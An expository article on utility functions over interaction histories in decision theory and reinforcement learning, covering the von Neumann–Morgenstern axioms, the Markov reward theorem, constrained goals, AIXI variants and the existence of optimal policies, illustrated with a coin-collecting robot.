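# Utility Functions over Interaction Histories: Task Goals, Intrinsic Motivation, Discounting and Risk

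## Agents, histories and utility functions

A utility function over interaction histories assigns a number to each possible sequence of actions and observations between an agent, such as a robot, program, animal or person, and its environment. Better sequences get higher numbers. When chance plays a part, one way of acting is better than another if its expected number is higher. Researchers in decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical feedback) use these functions to describe what an agent pursues without describing how it works inside. They can represent an assigned task, impatience, a taste for novelty or a dislike of risk.

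### Histories, policies and environments

At each step the agent performs an action and the environment returns an observation. A history is the sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂…, which may be finite or infinite. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, after each finite history. An environment e is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after each finite history and action. Both rules may depend on the whole history so far.

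Together the two rules fix the probability of every history. One multiplies the probability of each action under the policy by the probability of each observation under the environment, in the order in which they come:

P(a₁o₁a₂o₂…) = π(a₁) × e(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁o₁) × e(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × …

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same product but puts the observation first in each step. It defines a goal as a ranking of histories, or of probability distributions over histories. The environment is not part of this definition, but it limits which histories or distributions the agent can bring about.

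The running example is a robot that takes three steps. At each step it enters room A or room B and observes how many coins it finds. Room A always holds one coin. Room B holds three coins or none, with equal probability on every visit. Each step has three possible outcomes (A with one coin, B with three, B with none), so there are 27 possible histories of three steps. Suppose the robot's policy is to enter B until it finds coins there and to enter A from then on. The history "B, none; B, three; A, one" then has probability ½ × ½ = ¼, because the policy is deterministic and each visit to B contributes a factor of ½.

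| Policy | Possible totals, with their probabilities | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 coins (certain) | 3 |
| B until it finds coins, then A | 5 coins (½), 4 (¼), 3 (⅛), 0 (⅛) | 3.875 |
| Always B | 9 coins (⅛), 6 (⅜), 3 (⅜), 0 (⅛) | 4.5 |

### Rewards, returns and utilities

A reward is a number the agent receives at a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards, and a discounted return gives later rewards smaller weights. A utility is assigned to a whole history. If the history determines the rewards, it also determines the return, so a return is one kind of utility over histories.

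If the robot's utility is its total number of coins, the expected utility of any policy is 3 plus half the expected number of visits to B, because each visit to B brings 1.5 coins on average and each visit to A brings one. Always B is therefore the best policy, with an expected utility of 4.5, compared with 3 for always A. A different utility can change this ranking in the same rooms. If the utility is 1 for ending with at least three coins and 0 otherwise, always A is best, because it succeeds with certainty while always B fails one time in eight.

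### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ranking policies by expected utility is a substantive assumption, since an agent could instead judge a policy by the worst history it might lead to, or by the most likely one. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions under which an agent's preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) amount to a ranking by expected utility. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies their theorem to lotteries over a finite number of trajectories (histories).

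There are four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it still does so when a toss of a coin, fair or weighted, may replace either of them by the same third lottery N.
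- Continuity: if L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b. Counting coins in tens or starting the count at seven would not change the robot's choices. Ratios of differences in u also stay the same. Under "total coins", the step from three coins to nine is worth twice the step from none to three, so three coins for certain are exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of nine coins with nothing otherwise.

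No policy gives the robot that last gamble, because its chance of getting nine coins is at most one in eight. The axioms therefore require preferences over many more lotteries than any one environment supplies, and an observer watching the robot in its two rooms could check only a few of those preferences.

Some of the axioms are easier to defend than others. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the familiar argument for transitivity: an agent with cyclical preferences will pay to trade around the cycle and end up poorer. Completeness is harder to defend. As Bowling and colleagues note, being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana differs from having no preference at all, and some theories of utility omit the axiom. Independence met with scepticism from the start. An agent that satisfies all four axioms need not calculate anything; the theorem shows only that its preferences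 are those of an expected-utility maximiser. The theorem also does not break u up into rewards. For rewards that each depend only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over from one step to the next.

### What an agent does, what it would do, and how

"Behaviour" can mean the history that occurs, such as the robot's three trips to B, where it found none, then three, then none. It can also mean the policy, which specifies both what the robot did and what it would have done after histories that did not occur.

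The gap between the two is large even with two rooms and three steps. The robot may have to choose at the start, after any of three one-step histories, or after any of nine two-step histories. That makes 13 decision points and 2¹³ = 8,192 deterministic policies, of which 1,024 are consistent with the three visits to B just described. One of these always chooses B. Another would have switched to A if the first visit had yielded three coins. A single run in which the first visit yielded nothing does not show which of these two policies the robot is following.

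Repeating the run many times rules out some policies but does not identify which one the robot follows. Sixty-four policies produce exactly the same probability distribution over histories as always B, because they differ only in what the robot would do after entering A, which it never does. Every utility function over histories therefore gives all 64 the same expected value in this environment. They would behave differently only if something, such as a wheel slip, put the robot in room A against its policy.

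The distinction also matters for how one states a task. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* mentions stating it as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by policies. They argue that if the goal is a policy, the agent only has to carry it out or rewrite it in another form, and intelligence surely involves more than that. They start from preferences over histories and let the agent find a policy that serves those preferences.

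An agent's mechanism is whatever inside it produces the policy, such as memory, a learning rule, stored goals or a search procedure. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes an "agent function", which is abstract and maps each sequence of percepts to an action, from an "agent program", which runs on a particular machine, has internal states and implements an agent function. Three robots could share the policy of always going to B but have different mechanisms. The first could have jammed steering, the second could look up the answer in a table of 13 entries, and the third could work out at each step that 1.5 is more than 1.

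Russell and Subramanian describe utility as "external to the agent and its environment". It defines the problem that the designer has to solve, and an agent may or may not contain a representation of it. Their utility function scores the successive states of the environment, some of which the agent may never observe, whereas a utility function over histories scores only actions and observations. The machine an agent runs on still limits what it can achieve, because an agent function can be well defined even if no program on that machine can implement it in time. For example, the ideal chess player under tournament rules maximises its expected points against its opponents, but Russell and Subramanian argue that no program on a personal computer can play that way, since working out the best move takes longer than the clock allows.

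### From AIXI's reward to a function of the history

The use of whole histories in the theory of AI owes much to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Hutter (2000) introduced it as AIξ in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. Each observation consists of an ordinary part and a reward. At every step the agent chooses the action with the highest expected sum of rewards from then until the end of its life, assuming it will keep choosing this way. If it knew the environment, it could find this action by working backwards from the last step, averaging over the possible observations, picking the best action, and repeating for the step before.

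AIXI does not know the environment's true probabilities, so it uses a weighted mixture of all the computer programs that could have produced its observations in response to its actions. A program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but it can be approximated. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one approximation learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

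In this model, the complete history serves as the "state" used in most reinforcement learning. Each state therefore occurs at most once in the agent's life, and Hutter does not have to assume that the latest observation contains everything relevant. AIXI's goal, however, is fixed. It maximises a numerical reward that it receives from outside.

Orseau and Ring (2011) loosened that restriction in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, obtaining several kinds of agent by changing what AIXI maximises and how far ahead it looks. The companion paper by Ring and Orseau, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, sets out the general form. A function u gives each finite history a utility between 0 and 1, and a function w gives weights to future steps. AIXI's reward is the special case in which u reads off the reward in the latest observation. Other choices of u yield an agent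 that seeks a set goal, one that tries to predict its next observation, and one that tries to learn as much as it can about its environment. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, submitted in September 2011, adopts nearly the same framework. Like Ring and Orseau's paper, it is concerned with agents that deceive themselves, for example with a "delusion box" that rewrites their observations.

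### Two conventions for u

In the work of Hibbard, Orseau and Ring, u is not the score of a whole life. The agent's value comes from evaluating u afresh after every step, multiplying each result by its time weight, and adding up. In the notation of Ring and Orseau, with ρ for the agent's probabilities and |h| for the length of the history h, two equations define the value at time t:

v(h) = w(t, |h|) × u(h) + the largest v(ha) over the possible actions a

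v(ha) = the sum over observations o of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

For the robot, let u(h) be the number of coins found at the latest step, divided by three to keep it between 0 and 1, and let every weight be 1. The division doesn't affect the choices, so the values here are given in coins. At the last step, A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.5, whatever came before. At the second step, A is worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and B is worth 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. At the first step, A is worth 1 + 3 = 4 and B is worth 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. The robot therefore enters B every time, and its expected total is 4.5 coins, as in the table.

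Under the other convention, u scores the complete history once. For the robot, u is the total after the third step. Mennen (2012), in the forum post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi*, describes a version of AIXI that assigns one utility value to the entire sequence of actions and observations instead of summing rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) develop the idea rigorously in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which in their view the earlier proposals had not done.

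A weighted sum of stepwise utilities is itself a function of the complete history, so one can easily convert the stepwise convention to the whole-history one. If the number of steps is fixed, one can also convert a whole-history utility to the stepwise convention by giving the last step a weight of 1 and all earlier steps a weight of 0. This second conversion takes more care for an endless history, because it has no last step.

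Mixing the two causes errors. If u(h) is the number of coins the robot has collected so far and is then summed over the three steps, a coin found at the first step counts three times and a coin found at the last step counts once. Finding three coins at the first step would score 9 and finding them at the last step would score 3, although the robot ends with three coins either way. The meaning of u at a finite history also differs. For Ring and Orseau, it is one part of a total that later steps add to. For Wyeth and Hutter, it is the final score of an interaction that stopped at that point. They need such scores because some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing observations, which can be interpreted as the agent's death. "Utility over histories", without further qualification, is best reserved for the function that scores the whole history once, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern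 theorem concerns the expected value of that function.

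## Task goals as utilities over histories, and when a reward signal can replace them

Many tasks have goals that concern a whole run rather than a single step, such as reaching the exit before the battery dies, visiting every room once, or finishing with at least three coins. A utility function over histories can express such a goal directly, but most reinforcement-learning algorithms need a reward at each step. According to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", this is no real restriction, because everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Whether he is right depends on how much of the past may be used to calculate the reward, and on which preferences count as goals.

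### Paying out the change in utility

Suppose u gives a number to every finite history, including the empty history ε. Let t stand for one step, meaning an action and the observation that follows it, and let h·t be the history h with t added at the end. Define the reward for step t after history h as

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Over three steps the rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε)

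The intermediate scores cancel, and u(ε) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards also has the highest expected utility. Bowling and colleagues note that this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true for anyone who accepts the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and lets the reward depend on the whole history.

When a task defines utility only for complete runs, the designer can score unfinished runs however is convenient, because those scores cancel when the rewards are added up. For example, the robot's utility might be 1 if it ends with at least three coins and 0 otherwise. If every unfinished run scores 0, the robot receives its whole reward at the last step. If an unfinished run scores 1 as soon as the robot holds three coins, the reward comes at that step.

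The subtraction matters most when utility can fall as well as rise. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner training for a fast marathon whose intermediate goal is to beat yesterday's time. If improvement is rewarded and getting slower is not penalized, the best plan is to slow down and improve again repeatedly. A reward equal to the change in utility avoids this because it is negative whenever utility falls.

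### How much the reward has to remember

If the robot gets a reward of 1 when its total reaches three coins, finding one coin in room A earns 1 when the robot already has exactly two coins and 0 otherwise. Finding three coins in room B earns 1 when the robot has fewer than three coins and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends on earlier steps as well as the latest one. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a reward can require complete memory of the history, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

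The three-coin goal needs far less than that. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a general way to find the smallest sufficient memory for a task of fixed length. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, have the same value under every plan for the remaining steps, and stay equivalent after any further step added to both. For the robot, the nine two-step histories fall into three groups: those with zero or one coin, exactly two, and three or more. One coin is no better than none at that point, since only B3 can still bring success. A step earlier, one coin is better than none, because two visits to A would bring the total to three. If the robot knows which step it is on, three memory states are enough at any time. A utility function that gave all 27 complete histories different values would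 allow no merging.

The best last step depends on these groups. With exactly two coins, the robot should enter A, which always succeeds, while B succeeds half the time. With fewer than two, it should enter B, because A cannot succeed. With three or more, either room will do.

The three-coin goal also ranks fixed plans in an unusual way. The order of the rooms makes no difference, so only the number of visits to B matters:

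| Visits to B, out of three | Expected coins | Chance of at least three coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | ½ |
| 2 | 4 | ¾ |
| 3 | 4.5 | ⅞ |

Every plan that mixes the two rooms does worse than both always A and always B. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest action and observation, cannot reproduce this ranking under ordinary discounting. Let a and b be the average rewards for visiting A and B. A plan's value is a weighted sum of a's and b's over the three steps, and the weights are positive and the same for every plan. The value of a mixed plan therefore lies between the values of always A and always B, so it cannot be lower than both.

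A Markov reward can still pick out the best policy in these two rooms, because a reward of 1 for each visit to A makes always choosing A optimal. But if a wheel slip sends the robot into B at the first step and it finds nothing, always choosing A is still optimal under this reward, even though two visits to A bring only two coins, too few to succeed. Entering B at both remaining steps would succeed three times in four.

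### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. To the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms they add a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when a step t comes before a history h, which they write t·h. For every step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two histories g and h, the agent is indifferent between these lotteries:

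- t·g with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise h
- t·h with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise g

The same must hold when g and h are themselves lotteries over histories. In terms of utility, the axiom amounts to

u(t·g) − u(t·h) = γ(t) × [u(g) − u(h)]

Putting t first multiplies the difference in utility between any two continuations by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, the agent is indifferent to which of two equally likely histories begins with t. Total coins satisfies the axiom with γ(t) = 1, because t adds the same number of coins to either history.

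The formula for rewards follows quickly. Since the zero of u is arbitrary, set u(ε) = 0, and define r(t) as the utility of the one-step history t. Letting h be the empty history then gives

u(t·g) = r(t) + γ(t)u(g)

Applying this again to the rest of the history gives, for three steps,

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

This is a sum of Markov rewards with a discount that may vary from step to step. A constant γ gives the usual discounted return. Conversely, for any utility of this form, subtracting u(t·h) from u(t·g) cancels r(t), which leaves the fifth axiom. Preferences therefore satisfy the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this kind represent them. The proof also exists in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

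The "if" direction means that a suitable reward exists whenever a designer's preferences satisfy the five axioms, so a goal that no Markov reward can represent must break at least one of them. The preferences determine the discount, and they determine the reward up to its unit. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds both from comparisons among lotteries of histories of at most two steps. For example, if doing t once is worth 1 and doing it twice is worth 1.9, γ(t) is 0.9. The "only if" direction means that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five axioms.

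Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use a condition that is easier to picture, called memorylessness. Any step must either leave the agent's ranking of all continuations unchanged or, like the end of a game, make the agent indifferent between all of them. Together with the first four axioms, this yields the same formula, except that γ(t) may exceed 1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) takes a similar equation from Silviu Pitis's 2019 theorem, which adds dynamic consistency to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Pitis's preferences concern what follows from a given state, so they already don't depend on what came before it. Dynamic consistency alone would not guarantee this, because an agent in Haskell's framework always agrees with its future self and may still care about everything that has happened.

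The theorem covers all lotteries over histories, not only those that one environment allows, so if a goal breaks an axiom, no Markov reward can represent it in every environment. A Markov reward may still work in a known environment, as the reward for visiting A did until the wheel slipped.

### Why the three-coin goal fails

The three-coin goal breaks the fifth axiom. Let t be A1, let g be A1A1, which has two coins, and let h be B0B0, which has none. Both g and h fall short of three coins, so u(g) = u(h) = 0. With A1 in front, g reaches three coins and h reaches one, so u(t·g) = 1 and u(t·h) = 0. The axiom requires

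1 − 0 = γ(t) × (0 − 0)

and no value of γ(t) makes that true. In terms of lotteries, the one that contains t·g succeeds at least half the time and the one that contains t·h never succeeds, so the robot is not indifferent.

Giving two-step histories scores other than 0, on the grounds that they are unfinished, does not help. Let v be any function that scores the last two steps, and suppose that a complete run is worth r(t) + γ(t)v(g), where t is its first step and g is the rest.

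- After A1, the ending A1A1 succeeds and the ending A1B0 fails, so v must give them different scores.
- After B0, both of these endings fail. Since their scores differ, γ(B0) must be 0.
- After B0, however, the ending A1B3 succeeds and A1B0 fails, so γ(B0) cannot be 0.

Wanting three coins is not irrational, because the goal is an expected utility and so satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Whether a goal satisfies the fifth axiom, however, depends on what each observation contains. If the robot's observations include a display of how many coins it holds, the latest observation shows whether the total has just reached three, and a Markov reward can express the goal. Reward machines, one of the methods that *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares, generalise this idea. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks a limited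 number of facts about the past and gives rewards according to its own state. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar extension for a designer who observes more than the agent does.

### Goals stated as policies

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had approached the question from the other end. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. The environment has finitely many states, Bob always sees the current one, and his policy picks an action for each state. Alice may state her task as a set of acceptable policies or as a partial ranking of policies or trajectories. For each of these forms, the authors found tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works. (Abel and Ho's later summary has such a task existing in every finite environment, which is too strong: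 with only one available action there is only one policy, and any reward will do.)

Their two best-known counterexamples fail for different reasons. In the "steady state" case, Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. An agent that takes action 2 in the left state never reaches the right state, so this policy produces exactly the same histories as the policy that takes action 2 in both states, which Alice rejects. No utility over histories can distinguish the two policies, so no reward can either, however much of the history it depends on. The same is true of the robot's 64 policies that always enter B in practice.

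Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assumption, since they derive preferences between policies from preferences between the histories those policies produce. A designer who cares what the robot would do in an emergency can still work within this assumption if the emergency has some chance of happening. Once the designer includes that chance in the environment, the two policies produce different histories, and a utility function can rank them.

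In the "entailment" case, the agent visits both states and Alice wants it to take a different action in each. She accepts "1 then 2" and "2 then 1", and rejects "1 then 1" and "2 then 2". The arithmetic is simplest if the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the total discounted reward from always choosing action 1 or action 2 in the left state, and let y₁ and y₂ be the same for the right state. Then

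(x₁ + y₂) + (x₂ + y₁) = (x₁ + y₁) + (x₂ + y₂)

The two acceptable policies have the same combined value as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues mention a more natural task with the same difficulty, which is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, no matter which.

A utility over histories can express the entailment task by giving 1 to histories in which the agent's actions in the two states differ and 0 to the rest. But the task violates the fifth axiom. After action 1 on the left, action 2 is better on the right, while after action 2 on the left, action 1 is better. Multiplying by a nonnegative γ(t) cannot produce this reversal. As with the coins, the remedy is a state that carries the missing information, and Abel and colleagues later resolved this counterexample by constructing one.

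*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives polynomial-time algorithms for checking whether a task has this problem. For a fixed policy, the environment determines how often the agent visits each state, so the policy's value is a linear function of the rewards. The algorithms can therefore turn the task into linear equations and inequalities, and either find a reward that satisfies them or establish that none exists. If the reward may take only a limited set of values, finding a suitable one becomes NP-hard. Alice also needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

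To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not isolated exceptions, at least among arbitrary sets of policies. But the tasks people want done are not random sets, so the experiment does not measure how often a designer would encounter a task that no reward can express.

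### Constrained goals

Extra memory does not help with every goal. Engineers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. The standard formulation of this problem, the constrained Markov decision process, applies the limit to an expected value. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence and continuity, two of the original von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

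Suppose the robot can produce three histories. L has six coins and two scratches, M has three coins and one scratch, and N has neither coins nor scratches. The robot's goal is to maximize the expected number of coins while keeping the expected number of scratches at or below one. Under this goal, any lottery over these histories that meets the limit is better than any that exceeds it.

By this standard M is better than L, because L breaks the limit. Suppose we now mix each of them with N, with equal probability. The mixture of L and N yields three coins and one scratch on average, and the mixture of M and N yields one and a half coins and half a scratch. Both are within the limit, so the mixture with L is now better, and this reversal violates independence.

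The same histories violate continuity. M is better than N and N is better than L, so continuity requires some mixture of M and L to be exactly as good as N. But any mixture that includes L has more than one expected scratch and is worse than N, while M alone is better than N.

If M is unavailable, the best choice is to toss a fair coin between L and N, which gives three expected coins within the limit. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, stress that a constrained goal may have only a randomised optimum, whereas a scalar reward always allows a deterministic one. Adding a penalty for scratches does not solve the problem. L is best if the penalty is below three coins per scratch, and N is best if it is higher. At exactly three coins, L, N and every mixture of them are equally good, so no penalty makes the fair toss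 the only optimum.

Goals about the probability of success can fail in a related way. Suppose the robot must get at least three coins with a probability of 0.8 or more, and any higher probability is no better. It follows the "always A" plan with probability q and otherwise follows a plan with one visit to B. Its chance of success is ½ + q/2, so it meets the requirement when q is at least 0.6. All values of q below 0.6 are equally bad, and all values from 0.6 up are equally good. The expected value of a utility over histories is linear in q, so it cannot jump at 0.6 and cannot represent this ranking. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves the general result.

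Under a limit on expected scratches, the plan "L on heads, N on tails" is acceptable before the toss. If the coin lands heads, the robot makes two scratches, although L on its own breaks the limit. The plan was acceptable only because the coin could have landed tails. This is odd, but it makes sense for someone who runs a large fleet of robots and cares about the average. That person could also treat the fleet's activity as one history and limit its total scratches. For a single robot, the case for independence looks stronger.

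### Vectors, logic and the defence of scalar reward

Some designers want safety to take absolute priority, instead of a limit on an average. Shakerinava and colleagues study agents for which one outcome is so bad that any increase in its probability outweighs every other consideration. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, so representing them takes a pair of numbers rather than one. The agent compares policies by the probability of avoiding the unsafe outcome and uses ordinary expected utility only to break ties.

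In finite environments, with suitable discounting, such "lexicographic" goals always have an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The need to randomise therefore comes from giving up independence, not from giving up continuity alone. However, an absolute priority means that the robot would forgo any number of coins to make a fall down the stairs less likely by even one part in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that these goals suit only cases where no trade-off is permissible, which may be uncommon.

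The broadest comparison of goal languages so far is in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which covers 17 of them and settles, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Many are incomparable. Linear temporal logic, for instance, states goals such as "eventually reach the exit and never touch the fire". Each trajectory either satisfies the formula or does not, so in a deterministic environment the logic cannot rank three deterministic policies in strict order, which Markov rewards can do. A long-run average reward is unaffected by what happens in any finite opening stretch. The paper concludes that no formalism is both highly expressive and straightforward to optimise. The comparison assumes a constant discount and policies that depend only on the current state, so it rates Markov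 rewards as less expressive than they would be with the variable discount of Bowling and colleagues.

Any utility over trajectories can be written as a function of a discounted Markov return. For the robot, let B0 earn 0, A1 earn 1 and B3 earn 2, and give the three steps weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. A return of 0.21 then means B0, B3, A1. The digits identify the history, so a suitable function of the return can assign any utility to it. But that function now contains the difficulty of the goal and may be too irregular for a learning algorithm to use, so this expressive power can mean little in practice.

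The dispute over scalar reward is partly about this practical side. According to the same paper, Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising a scalar reward is enough to drive most intelligent behaviour, and Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that advanced AI needs rewards with several components, particularly if it is to be aligned with human aims. Bowling and colleagues agree that vector rewards can express more, but only by giving up at least one axiom. They also set aside psychological evidence that people violate the axioms, arguing that people's behaviour in pursuit of a goal is distinct from the goal they would state.

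That defence is strong against the claim that a single number cannot balance several concerns. A scalar reward can balance safety, punctuality and energy use in an autonomous taxi, provided the designer is willing to specify how much each counts against the others. Even Hamidi and Deacon, who are critics, accept that having many drives is not in itself a problem, because a fixed function can combine them and the agent's state can include whatever changes their relative importance. The defence is weaker where the fifth axiom fails, because a goal can break that axiom without being irrational, and the designer then has to supply the missing memory.

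Hamidi and Deacon object instead that living things violate two of the original axioms. Against completeness, they argue that no common scale can rank organisms that evolved in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers. This shows at most that evolution provides no overall ranking of organisms. A grasshopper could still have complete preferences over its own possible histories. Against independence, they treat survival as a constraint, as when an animal gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit. This objection is sound if the limit applies to expected risk. But death is an event within a history, and a utility function can give it a very low value without violating any axiom. An animal with that utility function would take a slightly greater risk for enough food, whereas one with a strict limit would not, so experiments that vary the amount of food could help distinguish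 the two.

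## When maximising a utility over histories has a solution

The robot with three steps has 8,192 deterministic policies, so at least one of them has the highest expected utility. An agent that acts forever has infinitely many policies, and there may be no best one, just as there is no largest number below 1. Expected utility can also be ambiguous if the agent's beliefs cover only part of an infinite history. It can also be a sum with no finite value.

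### Waiting one more step

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the first problem with a simple game. At each step the agent either waits or collects. If it first collects at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, and it never receives anything else. There is no discounting.

| Step at which the agent collects | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | ½ | ⅔ | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 |

Collecting at step t + 1 is always better than collecting at step t, so any policy that collects can be improved by waiting one more step. Randomising the collection time does not help, because delaying it by one step is still an improvement.

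Planning one step at a time makes things worse, because the agent waits for ever and gets nothing. However long it has waited, it can still get as close to 1 as it likes, so the value of its position is 1. Collecting gives less than 1 and waiting keeps the value at 1, so the agent always waits. Streufert (2023), in *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, calls a value function "persistent" for a strategy if the value stays the same from each decision point to the next, and "authentic" if it equals the utility that the strategy produces. In the waiting game, a constant value of 1 is persistent for endless waiting but not authentic.

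The agent could settle for a policy that is nearly best. If it is willing to lose 0.01, it can collect at step 100. But 0.01 is arbitrary, and an agent that reconsiders at step 100 still has the same reason to wait.

### Continuity

In Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility u, and observations need not contain a reward. To guarantee that such a policy exists, they require u to be continuous. For an infinite history ω, this means

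u(ω) = lim inf u(ω′) = lim sup u(ω′)

where, for each n, one takes the infimum (greatest lower bound) and the supremum (least upper bound) of u over all histories ω′ that share the first n steps of ω, and then lets n grow. In words, a range of final utilities is still possible after n steps, and this range must close in on u(ω). What happens in the distant future can therefore make very little difference.

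In the waiting game, the range after n waits runs from 0 to 1 for every n, so u is not continuous at the history of endless waiting. A discounted return is continuous if the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, because the total weight left for later steps shrinks to zero. For example, multiplying the payoff in the waiting game by 0.9ᵗ makes step 4 the best time to collect. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) make the same point with a very similar game in *Time Consistent Discounting*.

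If there are finitely many possible actions and observations, continuity is enough to guarantee an optimal policy. Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the supremum. Infinitely many of these policies share the same first action. Among those, infinitely many also choose the same action after each one-step history, and so on for longer histories. These shared actions define a limit policy, which agrees with some policies arbitrarily far along the sequence for any given number of steps. By continuity, its expected utility equals the supremum. The set of policies is called compact because every sequence in it has a limit policy in this sense. Lattimore and Hutter use compactness to prove that an optimal policy exists for discounted rewards, and Wyeth and Hutter adapt the argument to continuous utilities. In the waiting game, the policies "collect at step t" have the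 limit "never collect", but its utility is 0 instead of the supremum, 1.

Continuity excludes some goals that people might want to state, such as "reach the exit eventually" and "never touch the fire", because success and failure can both remain possible after any number of steps. The fire goal still always has an optimal policy, because the argument above needs only upper semicontinuity, the half of the continuity condition which says that u(ω) is no lower than the lim sup. A history that never touches the fire has the highest utility, so it meets this condition. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same property to show that an optimal policy exists when an agent maximises its worst-case return over a set of possible environments. In 1977, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I* examined arbitrary utilities over endless sequences of states, with separate results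 for "upper convergent" and "lower convergent" ones.

The exit goal can lack an optimal policy. Suppose the agent has only one attempt, which succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t at step t. As in the waiting game, waiting another step always improves its chances, but waiting forever means never exiting. Long-run average reward can have the same problem, since the agent might have to choose when to stop preparing and start earning 1 − 1/t per step. A designer can restore continuity by adding a deadline, such as reaching the exit within 1,000 steps, but this changes the goal, because the agent is then indifferent between arriving at step 1,001 and never arriving.

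### Beliefs that cover only part of a history

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing observations. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can identify all of these programs to remove them.

Suppose an agent gives half its weight to a program that never prints anything and half to a fair coin that prints 0 or 1 at each step. The probability that the sequence begins with 0 is ¼, and the same is true of 1, so half of the probability is missing. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure. If ν(x) is the probability that a sequence begins with x, the semimeasure loss at x is

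L(x) = ν(x) − the sum of ν(xa) over every possible next symbol a

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how to make the probabilities add up to 1 by assigning the missing probability to an extra symbol. This does not determine how good or bad it is for the agent when that symbol occurs.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, since an agent that receives no observation can't act again. They prove that, for an agent that maximises its expected return, death is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward for ever.

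Wyeth and Hutter think it just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. On this reading the history continues, but the agent has no idea how. It considers every way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations and uses the one that gives the lowest expected utility. For a nonnegative u, this worst-case expectation is the Choquet integral

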